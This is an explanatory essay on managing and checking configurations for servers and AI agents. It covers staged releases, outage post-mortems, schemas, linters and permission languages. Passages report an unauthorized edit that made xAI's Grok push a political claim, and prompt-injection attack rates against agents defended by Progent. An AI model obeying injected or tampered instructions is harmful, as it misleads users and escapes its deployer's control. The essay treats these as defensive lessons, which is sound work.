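Facebook introduces new features more slowly. Engineers install the code with the feature switched off, then turn the feature on for 1%, 10% and 100% of employees, then for some users in one region, and finally, in similar steps, for everyone. They can turn it off at any point without changing the code.

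Even with these safeguards, configuration changes caused 16% of service-level incidents. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) cites this figure from the Facebook paper. It covers three months of high-impact incidents, according to *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the paper by Continuous Delivery 2.0. Of the incidents caused by configuration changes, 42% came from obvious errors (cited by Xu and colleagues) and 22% from valid changes that exposed bugs (cited in *Configuration Testing*, Xu and Legunsen, 2019), which leaves 36% for the third group, subtle errors.

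| Cause | Share of configuration incidents | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Common, obvious errors, such as typos | 42% | 6.7% |
| Subtle errors, such as an effect on load that was hard to predict | 36% | 5.8% |
| Valid changes that exposed a bug in the code | 22% | 3.5% |

Engineers at Facebook made more configuration changes than code changes, so the 16% does not show that a configuration change was riskier than a code change. The figure may even show that the safeguards worked.

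The 42% is more surprising, since review and validators should catch typos. Sun and colleagues, who have analyzed hundreds of incidents caused by configuration, write that trivial mistakes are rarely to blame because review and validation catch them. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but one possible explanation is that Facebook's validators covered only the rules that engineers had thought to write, which left typos in other settings to reviewers, who could miss them.

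Checking values cannot prevent the 22%. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an administrator turned on Hadoop's authorization checks, which is a valid setting. Because of a bug in the code, the checks did not recognize one maintenance operation, which failed when someone later tried to use it.

A canary release can miss errors too. One reviewer, in a 2016 post also titled *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, wondered whether ten minutes is enough to reveal a slow fault such as a memory leak, or damage to another application that the canary does not measure. People can also ignore a failed canary. *Continuous Delivery 2.0* describes a Facebook engineer who did so and released a change that caused crashes.

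### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

A staged release helps only if the stages cover everything the change affects. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 and published a post-mortem the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see details of tables they already had access to. One query worked correctly only while those details were hidden, and it now returned duplicate rows. Its output was a file of features, the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to tell bots from people, and the duplicates doubled the file's size. Cloudflare sends out a new version of this file every few minutes, so the oversized file soon reached every machine on the network. The program that read the file had a limit of 200 features, well above the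 usual number of about 60, and it crashed because the new file exceeded that limit.

The permission change was valid, and Cloudflare was rolling it out gradually across the database, but the file that depended on it went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout made the outage harder to diagnose. The query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack.

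An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers needed about two hours to become confident that the file was the trigger, and nearly another hour to restore an earlier version. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 the earlier file was back in place and most traffic was flowing.

Some customers were on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Those who had set rules to block bots would therefore have blocked real people as well.

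A program that receives an invalid configuration should usually keep the last working one and alert an operator instead of crashing. Cloudflare decided to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks user input, and to add more switches for turning features off globally. In May 2026, it announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented this outage and another on December 5. Changes made for safety need staged releases as much as any others, because they can also cause outages. According to Cloudflare (2026), this work contributed to an outage on February 20, 2026, when a change intended to replace a risky manual process with an automated one broke the service it was meant to protect.

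### Changes to Grok's prompt

A bad prompt can also reach every user at once, and it produces no error code. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone edited the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to users on the social network X. Grok then brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

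Users noticed the behavior, and xAI corrected it within hours. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company did not explain how someone was able to make the change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

IT-Online lists the controls that xAI promised in May:

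- publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can comment on changes
- additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review
- a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss

The second control addresses the main weakness. xAI already had a review process, but it depended on employees choosing to follow it, and someone got around it. Publishing the prompt is a weaker safeguard because outsiders may see a bad line only after Grok has started to follow it.

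These controls did not prevent another incident in July 2025, when Grok published antisemitic posts on X. xAI blamed a software update that had restored outdated instructions to Grok's prompt for about 16 hours. A reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt file could have missed them, because they came in through the code that assembles the prompt.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem even though nobody bypassed its process. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

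| Change | What was wrong | Time until Anthropic fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | A setting | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | A software bug | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) |
| New limits on the length of answers | A line in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon noticed the difference. Anthropic made it easier to see that they could raise the setting, but most kept the new default, just as server administrators tend to keep defaults. The new value was valid but wrong for many users, and Anthropic eventually reversed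 the change.

The prompt line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A reviewer would have had little reason to expect that limiting the length of its messages would make the model worse at programming.

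The bug was the hardest to find. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, where the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it difficult for employees to reproduce. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so at first the complaints looked like ordinary variation.

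Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model every time it changes the system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a "soak period" of limited use. More Anthropic employees will use the same version as customers.

A company that runs its own agent on Claude Code would have found none of these changes in its own files. It could have avoided the first by setting the effort level itself instead of relying on the default. To avoid the other two, it would have had to delay harness updates or test each one.

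### The same prompt with a new model

A model upgrade can change an agent's behavior even more. Version control shows only a changed model name, or no change at all if the deployer uses a name that always points to the vendor's latest version. But a different model now interprets every natural-language setting. A reviewer who rereads AGENTS.md will find nothing wrong because the file hasn't changed.

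Anthropic writes that each model behaves slightly differently, and that it adjusts Claude Code before every release. For instance, it wrote the line about length because Opus 4.7 was wordier than Opus 4.6. It has since told its developers to limit any change meant for one model to that model.

Yang and colleagues found that 5.9% of unstated requirements had a large drop in accuracy between versions. At that rate, a prompt with ten unstated requirements would have roughly a 46% chance of at least one such drop, if the drops were independent (1 − 0.941¹⁰). The figure for current models could be quite different.

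An upgrade can make an agent safer, as Mythos 5.1 was in Anthropic's simulated cyber exercise, or more dangerous, as GPT-6 Astra was in the UK institute's simulations. These results don't measure how often an upgrade breaks a deployed agent's configuration, and a deployer can't infer that rate for its own agent from a vendor's general scores.

Keeping the old model avoids the problem only until the vendor retires it. Deployers should therefore specify an exact model version, so that they can choose when to switch, and should treat the switch as if they had changed every line of the model's input.

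### Canary releases and rollback for agents

Version control and review work for agents much as they do for servers. The record should cover prompts, instruction files, tool descriptions, permissions, and the versions of the model and harness, since an agent's behavior depends on all of them. Reviewers should also see the final text the harness assembles, because at both Cloudflare and xAI a bad result came from a change made elsewhere in the system.

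Canary releases need more adaptation. Facebook can judge a change in ten minutes because its servers handle huge numbers of requests and most faults show up quickly. If an agent does serious harm once in a thousand tasks, a canary of a hundred tasks would miss it about 90% of the time. Deployers can learn more from the same tasks by counting both losses and warning signs, such as tool calls that the permission system blocked or payments with no evidence attached.

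Some harms also take time to appear. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may not complain for a month, and a bank may take longer to report a disputed payment. The canary has to last long enough for these reports to arrive, or staff have to inspect a sample of the agent's decisions during the canary.

Rollback restores an agent's configuration but does not undo what the agent has done with it. Cloudflare's traffic recovered after engineers replaced a file. An agent's owner can restore yesterday's prompt in seconds, but that does not bring back the money the agent has paid out or the emails it has sent. When an agent's actions cannot be undone, the deployer needs to test the new version before it is able to act. Facebook uses a suitable method called a shadow test, in which test servers receive copies of live traffic. An agent in a shadow test would receive copies of real requests, and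 its tools would record each call without carrying it out.

A rollback also has to cover text that the agent produced under the bad configuration. If the agent saved notes for later sessions, or a long conversation is still open, it will run on the old prompt but still read text produced under the new one. The simplest precaution is to keep each conversation on one version from start to finish and, after a rollback, to close the affected conversations and delete the notes saved from them.

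A deployer who discovers that a credential allows too much should revoke it immediately, so it makes sense to have a fast route for changes that reduce an agent's authority and a slow one for changes that increase it. The fast route still carries some risk, because a change made as part of an effort to improve security can cause a failure, as Cloudflare's change to its database did.

### Upgrading the refund agent's model

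Suppose the refund shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month and its owner wants to switch from `example-model-1` to `example-model-2`. AGENTS.md has never mentioned photos, but the old model nearly always requests a photo before refunding a damaged item, and the owner relies on this.

The shop first replays last month's requests with the new model, using a test payment account. The two models make the same decision in almost every case. This result is misleading because the records already include the photos that customers sent when the old model asked for them. The replay therefore doesn't test whether the new model would have asked.

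The shop then starts a canary release:

```yaml
# release-2.yaml (invented example)
model: example-model-2          # release-1 used example-model-1
share_of_customers_percent: 20
duration_days: 14
refund_limit_usd: 50
roll_back_to: release-1
```

Over two weeks, the new model handles 100 requests and the old one handles 400. The new model pays a refund in 68% of its cases and the old one in 60%. A gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in seven, so an employee might dismiss it. The shop also counts refunds for damaged items with no photo attached. The old model pays one in fifty of these requests, while the new model has paid 13 of its first 20. This difference is clear within days, so the shop can stop the trial without waiting for the overall refund rate to settle.

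If all eight extra refunds were unjustified and averaged $30, the canary cost the shop $240, which rolling back the model does not recover. Releasing the new model to everyone would have cost about $2,400 a month, and the log would have listed only successful refunds.

The employee goes back to `release-1` and adds a sentence to AGENTS.md: "Before you refund a damaged item, ask for a photo of the damage." This is a new configuration, so the canary has to start again. The shop should also test the sentence with the old model before relying on that combination, because Anthropic's line about length made both the new model and its predecessor worse. Until then, a rollback should restore the old model together with the old AGENTS.md.

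The second canary could still miss a rarer fault, such as a model that confuses two customers' orders once in a thousand requests. The shop therefore keeps the payment program's $50 limit throughout the release, even after two weeks have gone well.

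## Schemas, types and static checks

A static check examines the configuration without running the agent, so it can stop some errors before the agent acts, whereas a canary release reveals an error only after the new configuration is in use on real requests. The simplest static check compares the configuration with a schema, a machine-readable description of the available settings, their types and their allowed values.

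### How a schema check works

JSON Schema is a common language for describing JSON files. It also works for most YAML files, because they can be converted to JSON. The check parses the file and then tests four kinds of rule. Some examples below come from GitHub Next's *Validation Timing*, older documentation for a system described later in this section.

1. A parser turns the text into names and values. If someone forgets to indent a line, the parser may be unable to tell which setting the line belongs to, and it stops.
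2. Each value must have the right type. `timeout_minutes: "10"` fails because the quotation marks turn the number into text.
3. Each value must fall within a range or appear on a list. `engine: gpt4` fails because the only engines on the list are `copilot`, `claude`, `codex` and `custom`.
4. Every required key must be present, and the schema can also prohibit unknown keys.
5. Some rules involve several fields. For example, a file that says what to do above a refund limit must also contain a limit.

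JSON Schema accepts unknown keys unless the schema sets `additionalProperties: false`. Without that setting, a check still catches a misspelt required key, because the correct name is missing, but it does not catch a misspelt optional key. If the refund shop makes its daily cap optional and an employee types `daly_cap_usd: 500`, the file passes and the shop has no cap.

The checker also examines only the parser's output. When a key appears twice, many parsers keep only the last value, so the checker cannot report the duplicate.

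### A schema for the refund agent

The shop has to change its configuration slightly before a schema can do much for it. The description of the environment becomes a choice between `live` and `test`, and the text of AGENTS.md moves into the settings file, with a placeholder where the number was:

```yaml
environment: live
refund_limit_usd: 50
instructions: >
  Look up the order first. Refund only items that arrived damaged
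  or never arrived. For a refund over {{refund_limit_usd}} dollars,
  ask a member of staff and wait for approval.
```

When the agent starts, a small program writes AGENTS.md from this text, fills in the number, and adds the sentence that tells the model whether the shop is live. The schema is as follows:

```yaml
# refund-agent.schema.yaml (invented example; JSON Schema written as YAML)
type: object
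additionalProperties: false
required: [model, system_prompt, environment, tools, refund_limit_usd,
           above_limit, payment_credential, instructions]
properties:
  model: {type: string}
  system_prompt: {type: string}
  environment: {enum: [live, test]}
  tools: {type: object}
  refund_limit_usd: {type: number, exclusiveMinimum: 0, maximum: 100}
  above_limit: {const: wait_for_staff_approval}
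  payment_credential: {enum: [vault/payments-live, vault/payments-test]}
  instructions:
    type: string
    pattern: '\{\{refund_limit_usd\}\}'
    not: {pattern: '\$ ?[0-9]|[0-9] ?dollars'}
if:
  properties: {environment: {const: test}}
then:
  properties: {payment_credential: {const: vault/payments-test}}
else:
  properties: {payment_credential: {const: vault/payments-live}}
```

This would have stopped several of the shop's earlier errors:

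- The misspelt `refund_limt_usd` produces two messages, one for the unknown key and one for the missing limit.
- A limit of 500 exceeds the maximum of 100. It would otherwise be a legal but wrong value, but the owner has made it illegal by deciding in advance how high the limit may ever go.
- A test configuration with the live payment credential breaks the rule at the end.
- Instructions that contain "$50" fail, because the text must include the placeholder and may not contain a dollar amount in digits. "Fifty dollars" would still pass.

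*Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026) proposes a standard format for describing agents, in which a placeholder with no matching value must cause an error. If the program filling in the placeholder inserted nothing instead, the model would receive the words "for a refund over dollars". The proposal is one person's draft, which expired in September 2026, but this rule is worth copying. ADL also prohibits unknown keys, but it has no top-level field for a refund limit, so a shop might put the limit in the area reserved for vendors' own data. Programs may ignore the contents of that area, so a misspelt limit there could go undetected.

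Using a placeholder for the number in AGENTS.md also removes a safeguard. When the $50 is written there separately, someone could notice an extra zero in the structured setting because the two numbers would differ. With a placeholder, both numbers would be 500, so the shop depends on the schema's maximum to catch the mistake. That maximum would not catch a $100 holiday limit left in place in January.

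The schema also accepts other errors. A mistaken instruction such as "Refund items that arrived damaged, late or not at all" passes because it is valid text. A key that can do more than its name suggests passes because the schema checks the credential's name, not what the key allows.

### What CUE and Dhall add

JSON Schema's standard rules cannot compare two values in the same file. They can require a daily refund cap to be a positive number, but they cannot require it to be at least as high as the limit for one refund.

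CUE is a configuration language that can express such comparisons. It treats types, ranges and values alike, as statements about a field, and combines every statement it finds:

```cue
refund_limit_usd: number & >0 & <=100
daily_cap_usd:    number & >=refund_limit_usd
instructions:     "Over \(refund_limit_usd) dollars, ask staff."
```

If another file sets the limit to 50, CUE puts 50 into the sentence. If one file sets it to 50 and another to 100, CUE reports a conflict. Agent harnesses usually resolve such a conflict by precedence, so neither author sees it.

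Dhall is a small programming language for configuration. Its programs always finish and cannot change files or send messages. An author can write one function that takes the limit and returns both the structured setting and the sentence for the model, so the two cannot differ. Dhall is less convenient for checking ranges, because its type for natural numbers excludes −50 but excluding 500 takes a separate assertion.

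Liu says both languages catch errors while someone is writing a configuration, rather than at deployment, but describes their checks as limited to things like field types and required fields. This understates what CUE can do, because it can also compare values. The main drawbacks of both are that somebody has to learn the language and that a colleague in a hurry can still edit the output by hand, since it is an ordinary YAML or JSON file.

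### How much a schema can catch

No study has measured what share of agents' configuration errors a schema would stop. The closest guide is a study of server misconfigurations by Yin and colleagues, whose figures imply that 27% to 46% were illegal parameter values.

This range is rough for several reasons. Each end is the product of two shares that may come from different systems, so it may not describe any single system. A schema can't detect values that are illegal only on a particular machine, such as a path to a missing file. It also contains only the rules somebody thought to write, which may be how typos got past Facebook's validators.

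But a schema can catch some errors that the estimate leaves out. The shop's limit of 500 became invalid only when the owner set a maximum.

A schema probably catches a smaller share of configuration errors in agents than in servers, because so much of an agent's configuration is prose. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examined files that combine a structured header with written instructions. Of 8,575 changes to these files, 44.8% affected only the header, 37.8% only the instructions and 17.3% both. If half of an agent's configuration errors are in its prose, where a schema catches almost nothing, and the other half resemble server errors, a schema would catch 13% to 23% of the total.

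Those shares count errors without weighting them by harm. A missing refund limit can cost a shop far more than a dozen vague sentences about tone, and a schema that requires the limit will always catch the omission.

### A linter for agent configurations

A linter is a program that checks files against a fixed list of rules to find likely mistakes. Most linters' rules come from experience, but Liu derived a linter from a formal theory of what an agent configuration means.

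The theory is a typed lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every program is built from functions and each function's type limits what it can be combined with. Liu treats a call to the model as a function from text to text, without examining its inner workings. A list of tools becomes a choice between branches, and a setting such as `maxSteps: 20` becomes a loop that can repeat at most 20 times.

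Liu proves that such a loop ends within its limit as long as every model and tool call ends, and the proof assistant Coq has checked the core proofs. The theory also gives a maximum cost, which Liu calculates as $0.20 for 20 steps at $0.01 a call. However, the paper's tests allow two calls per step, which would raise the maximum to $0.40.

The linter has 26 rules. It reports an error if, for example:

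- the system prompt is empty or no model is named
- the step limit is zero
- the agent calls tools in a loop and has no way to finish
- a router, which passes each request to one of several agents, has no destinations
- a group of agents can talk to one another with no limit on turns

Liu collected 2,225 files from GitHub and ran the linter on the 835 that were valid agent configurations. These used six formats: one each for the frameworks CrewAI, LangChain, AutoGen and Dify, one for groups of agents, and one generic. The linter reported at least one error in 786 of the 835 configurations (94.1%).

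The most common error, in 483 files, was the lack of a tool for ending the task. When Liu revised the rule to allow for other ways of stopping, only 88 of the 483 still counted as errors. In 300 of the others, the framework itself ends the task. The 94% figure therefore does not mean that 94% of agents are broken.

To find out how many errors were real, Liu randomly sampled 50 from frameworks other than CrewAI and searched each project's code, documentation and environment files for the missing value.

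| Setting reported as missing | Errors in the sample | Missing everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Step limit | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Model | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Total | 50 | 27 (54%) |

The other 23 were false alarms because Python code or an environment variable (a value the operating system passes to a program) supplied what the file lacked. Liu's proof that every reported error is a genuine defect holds only for the configuration the linter reads, so the linter can report a missing prompt when the developer has written it in Python.

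The sample of 50 findings includes 14 about the step limit, but Liu's count for all 835 files includes only one such error. Some of the sampled findings were therefore probably warnings, which the linter treats as less serious than errors. Without the 14 step-limit findings, 17 of the remaining 36 (47%) were real.

Liu then added a program that searches the Python code for missing values. It cleared 22 of the 23 false alarms and raised precision to 96%. In a larger sample of 175, precision rose from 51% to 100%, though the search also dismissed one real error. The 100% is less reliable than the 96%, because Liu relied on general knowledge of the framework for the 75 CrewAI files in that sample and did not inspect each project. A deployer can avoid most such false alarms by checking the settings after the software combines the files, the code and the environment variables.

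"Real" here means only that the value was missing everywhere. Liu did not show that any of the 27 agents had failed. The linter also found all 42 faults that Liu added to working configurations, but its rules were written to find those faults.

None of the rules described above concerns how much an agent may do. The theory treats the inputs and outputs of a model or tool as text, so it does not distinguish a tool that pays $50 from one that pays $5,000.

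### Typed formats for whole agents

Several projects have tried to give agent configurations a typed format from the start. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) presents Oracle's format, which is designed to let a team define an agent once and run it in different frameworks.

Every part of an agent in this format has a type. An agent must contain a model, and a flow (a fixed sequence of steps) must have a starting point. Tools and steps declare their inputs and outputs in JSON Schema. A placeholder in a prompt, such as `{{request}}`, automatically becomes an input of type string, and software that loads the file must check that the declared inputs match the ones it derives. The format contains no executable code. Prompts and tool descriptions are still prose, so a checker can confirm that a prompt receives a refund limit but not that the sentence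 around it makes sense.

Amini and colleagues tested whether the format was portable, not whether it prevented errors. They ran the same specifications in four frameworks on three benchmarks. The agents worked in all four, which Amini and colleagues take as confirmation of consistent behavior. But on a simulation of retail customer service, one specification with one model (GPT-4.1) completed 62.5% of tasks in CrewAI and 73.5% in AutoGen. They attribute the differences on this benchmark to the frameworks, which add different instructions to the system prompt and request tool calls in different ways. A valid configuration can therefore behave differently when a deployer changes the framework.

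GitHub put a typed format into wider use in June, when it released GitHub Agentic Workflows as a public preview (GitHub, 2026). A developer writes one Markdown file for a recurring task, such as sorting bug reports. The file's header sets the schedule, permissions, tools and permitted outputs, and the body gives the agent's instructions in prose.

A compiler turns this file into an ordinary GitHub automation script. According to GitHub's *Compilation Process*, the compiler checks the header against a schema, allows only approved expressions and merges in any imported files. In the default strict mode, according to the independent *Agentic Workflows Book*, it also rejects any workflow that requests direct write access to the project. This static check catches excessive permissions, which a check of types and ranges would miss. The agent runs with read-only access and proposes its changes in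 a file, and a separate job with write access carries out the permitted ones.

The compiler does not check the meaning of the body, which holds the agent's instructions. The script loads the body when it runs, so a developer can change the instructions without recompiling. Imports can also loosen a valid configuration. The compiler adds any internet hosts that an imported file allows to the list of allowed hosts, and an imported tool server replaces one with the same name in the main file. Khelifi and colleagues found that 108 of 365 projects used at least one workflow whose source was in somebody else's repository, so the people who run an agent often depend on files that others can change.

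They also read the prose of 288 workflows. Even with a typed header available, 76.7% of the files used prose to set boundaries on what the agent could touch or do. Limits on time, retries, cost or similar resources appeared in 38.2%, and restrictions on the sandbox, network or permissions in 13.9%. The researchers did not compare the prose with the headers, so the headers may also have enforced some of these limits. In one Microsoft project, for example, the body includes the instruction "post at most one comment" and the header sets `max: 1`.

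Many problems remain after a workflow compiles. In *GH-AWTrace*, Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026) found 25,014 compiled workflows in 5,051 repositories, and 31.7% of the logs with any content came from failed runs. They did not assign causes to the failures, and neither they nor GitHub measured how many errors the compiler prevents. In one example, the model provider rejected the agent's credentials. In another, an agent had to sort a bug report that a security filter prevented it from reading. If the filter was working as its owner intended, the task conflicted with the agent's permissions, although a schema would accept each on its own.

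### Permission languages

A schema checks settings before a run. A permission language lets a deployer write rules that a program applies to each action during the run, and those rules can have types too.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, places such a program between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, states whether to allow or forbid a call, and sets conditions on the call's typed arguments. In simplified form, the refund limit would need two rules:

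```
allow  issue_refund when amount <= 50
forbid issue_refund when not (amount <= 50), then ask a person
```

Progent checks forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. If an employee misspells the tool's name in the first rule, the agent cannot pay any refunds, and somebody will soon notice. By contrast, the mistyped deny rule in Claude Code left the agent free to act.

Rules can also change during a task. A language model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A program called a solver then determines exactly whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not. If they do, they need approval. Otherwise, they take effect at once. A deployer could use the same comparison on ordinary configuration changes and send only those that increase an agent's authority to a reviewer.

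In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB, while the agents remained about as useful. To imitate a careless user, the researchers approved every proposed expansion automatically. These results against attackers are strong, but they do not show how often a deployer writes the wrong rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent includes a type checker and a tool for finding overlapping conditions, but still judges that writing its rules by hand is error-prone.

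Cedar, Amazon's general-purpose open-source language for access rules, works similarly. It denies any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that permit it. If a deployer describes the types of users, actions and resources in a schema, Cedar's validator rejects rules that mention a nonexistent attribute. Cedar's developers have used the proof checker Lean to prove that it applies rules correctly, but those proofs can't show whether a shop meant $50 or $500.

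In both systems, the typed part is the rule about an action. The agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request remain prose.

### Which limits can leave the prose

One objection is that types cover the part of a configuration that was already fairly safe. A program can reject a bad port number, but the errors that make agents dangerous are in sentences about what to delete, whom to pay and where the agent is working. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes an agent whose procedure is written in ordinary language, and notes that "the model is free to deviate" from its steps. Adding a schema to the rest of the file would not make the model follow them.

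A deployer can often move a limit out of the prose. Khelifi and colleagues recommend this for firm limits, with the body left to explain conditions and expectations. For example, one workflow in their sample tells the agent to publish its article by minute 42 because of a hard deadline at minute 45. A timer can enforce the deadline, but the advice to finish early has to remain an instruction.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) uses a language model to translate written access rules into Rego, a language for rules that a program can enforce, and checks the result with a schema, a linter, a compiler and tests. The model can translate the same sentence into different valid rules on different runs, so a person still has to confirm that the rule matches what the deployer meant. That review happens once, before the agent acts, whereas a model interprets a limit written in prose again in every conversation.

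The reply works for the refund agent's most important limit but only partly for its other rules. The last rule in this table is one the shop might add.

| Rule in prose | What a program can enforce | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask staff about refunds over $50 | Hold every refund over $50 | The amount, up to $50 |
| Look up the order first | Refuse a refund until the agent has looked up that order | How to interpret the record |
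| Refund only items that arrived damaged or never arrived | Require a photo or a record of non-delivery | Whether the photo shows the damage |
| Don't promise a refund before staff approve it | Nothing, unless the program also writes the message | What to tell the customer |

A program can enforce a limit that it can check using the information it has when the agent acts. Limits on amounts, counts, recipients, file locations and the order of steps usually meet this condition, though some require the program to keep a record of earlier actions. Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so they can stop a $51 refund but not the eleventh $50 refund in a day. To enforce a daily cap, the payment program has to keep a running total.

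Settings cannot fully enforce limits that depend on judgment. For example, no setting can determine whether a mug in a photo broke in the post or in the customer's kitchen. Progent has the same limitation because it cannot prevent harm that an agent does through tool calls its task requires. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to favor one product among several valid choices.

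Limits on what an agent writes are also hard to enforce in code, and Progent does not attempt to do so. In one workflow that Khelifi and colleagues examined, the agent may consider whether a contributor is a project maintainer but must not reveal this in public comments. The deployer can't withhold the information, because the agent needs it. A filter could block the word "maintainer", but not a reply that reveals the contributor's status by being unusually deferential.

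## Checking meaning and testing behaviour

A schema check does not catch mistaken instructions, or keys that allow more than their names suggest. To find such errors, a deployer has to compare the configuration with something outside the file, such as other configurations, a statement of what the deployer wants, the agent's behaviour, or the network and accounts the agent will use.

### Comparison with similar machines

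Wang, Platt and colleagues (2004), in *Automatic Misconfiguration Troubleshooting with PeerPressure*, looked for wrong settings on a Windows PC by comparing it with many others. They assumed that an application works on most machines, so the most common value of a setting is probably a correct one. With this method, nobody has to write down the correct value.

The user first runs the faulty application while a tracer records every entry it reads from the Windows Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. PeerPressure treats each of these entries as a suspect. It looks up the same entries in a database of 87 PCs and estimates the probability that each suspect is the cause:

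```
P = (N + c) / (N + c·t + c·m·(t − 1))

N = machines in the sample
t = number of suspects
m = machines in the sample that share the suspect's value
c = different values in the sample, plus one for values not seen yet
```

PeerPressure assigns a setting a high probability of being the cause of a fault when few other machines share its value and the setting rarely varies between machines. The second condition keeps PeerPressure from flagging entries such as the last web page visited, which differ on nearly every machine.

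PeerPressure ranked the true cause first in 12 of 20 real problems with known causes, although the median problem had 1,171 suspects. This worked because PCs are so alike. Only one value appeared in the sample for 87% of the entries in the database. Heavily customized PCs produced more false suspects. PeerPressure could not help with a browser toolbar that only two machines in the database had, because both had the same fault.

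PeerPressure also runs only after a user notices a failure, so an overly broad permission would never trigger it. EnCore, a tool from 2014, checks configurations without needing a failure first. According to *Software Configuration Learning and Recommendation*, it learns from the whole machine as well as the configuration file, and from relations between settings. It found 37 new misconfigurations in 25 public machine images (ready-made systems that customers copy) on Amazon's cloud, and 24 more in 22 images on a private cloud. Some of these errors could cause outages or security problems.

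Suppose a shop runs a refund agent with ten settings, and 40 other shops run agents with the same software and settings. The shop's file lists a full-access key for the payment server, while the other 40 all use a read-only key. PeerPressure's formula gives a 70% probability that this setting is the faulty one. The shop has also mistyped its refund limit as $500. No other shop uses that limit, but the formula gives this setting only 24% because the other shops use 20 different limits. EnCore's approach might also find a test description paired with a live credential, since each is common alone but the pair is rare.

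Structured settings may therefore be similar enough to compare if many deployers use the same harness for the same job. Instruction files are much harder to compare. *ConfEx* (2020) describes a framework that finds and parses text files so that tools such as PeerPressure, which require named values, can use them. An AGENTS.md file has no named values to extract. Two deployers can word the same policy quite differently, and changing a single word can reverse a policy.

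The most common value can also be the wrong one. If a framework does not require a login by default and most deployers leave it that way, a comparison will flag the careful deployer who turned the login on. Copies cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues advise excluding machines under the same automatic management from the sample, and a hundred agents made from one template would all share the template's mistakes.

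*Concord* (Beckett, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that learns checks from example network configurations, applies them to new or changed ones, and flags the specific lines that look wrong. A company with many agents could do something similar, using its own reviewed configurations as the examples.

### Review by a language model

A language model has already learned from manuals, forum posts and other people's configuration files, so it doesn't need a sample of similar machines for comparison. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models*, used this idea to build a checker called Ciri. Ciri sends the model a configuration file, a few labeled examples of valid and faulty files, and any code it can find that uses the settings. It repeats the query several times and keeps the most frequent answer.

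Ciri found 45 of 51 real misconfigurations in server software with Claude 3 Opus, and 33 with the weakest of the five models tested. Of the six errors that Claude 3 Opus missed, three were inconsistencies between settings and three depended on the machine.

Ciri did worse in a larger test on ten systems, where half the files were valid and half contained one inserted error. Depending on the model, only 40% to 60% of the settings it flagged were faulty. It found 55% to 83% of the faulty settings.

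Claude 3 Sonnet had the best overall score. It flagged 85% of the faulty configuration files, and 75% of the files it flagged were faulty. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, because most files people submit for checking are presumably fine. If only one file in twenty contained an error, these figures imply that about one flagged file in seven would be faulty.

The models were best at finding errors that a schema can also catch. They were scored on a combination of precision and the share of errors found, where 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.8 for format and range errors, but only 0.3 for errors that involved two settings or a particular software version. For instance, one file set how often HBase, a database, should renew its authentication keys but had authentication turned off, and the models missed the error.

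Ciri was also better at finding errors in settings that people often discuss online, though it raised more false alarms about them. Nobody outside the refund shop has written about `refund_limit_usd`, so Ciri may be worse at finding errors in that setting.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are probably much better at relating one setting to another. But even a better model won't have a shop's policy unless somebody provides it.

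The hand-checked results of dos Santos and colleagues imply a precision of 57% for contradictions in prose, compared with 83% to 94% for the other three problems they checked this way. At 57%, a deployer reads about three false warnings for every four real ones, which is little extra work for a file that governs payments. The model may also miss contradictions, so a report with no warnings is weak evidence that the file has no contradictions.

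A separate review is useful even though the agent reads the same text, because models are more likely to report conflicts when asked about them directly.

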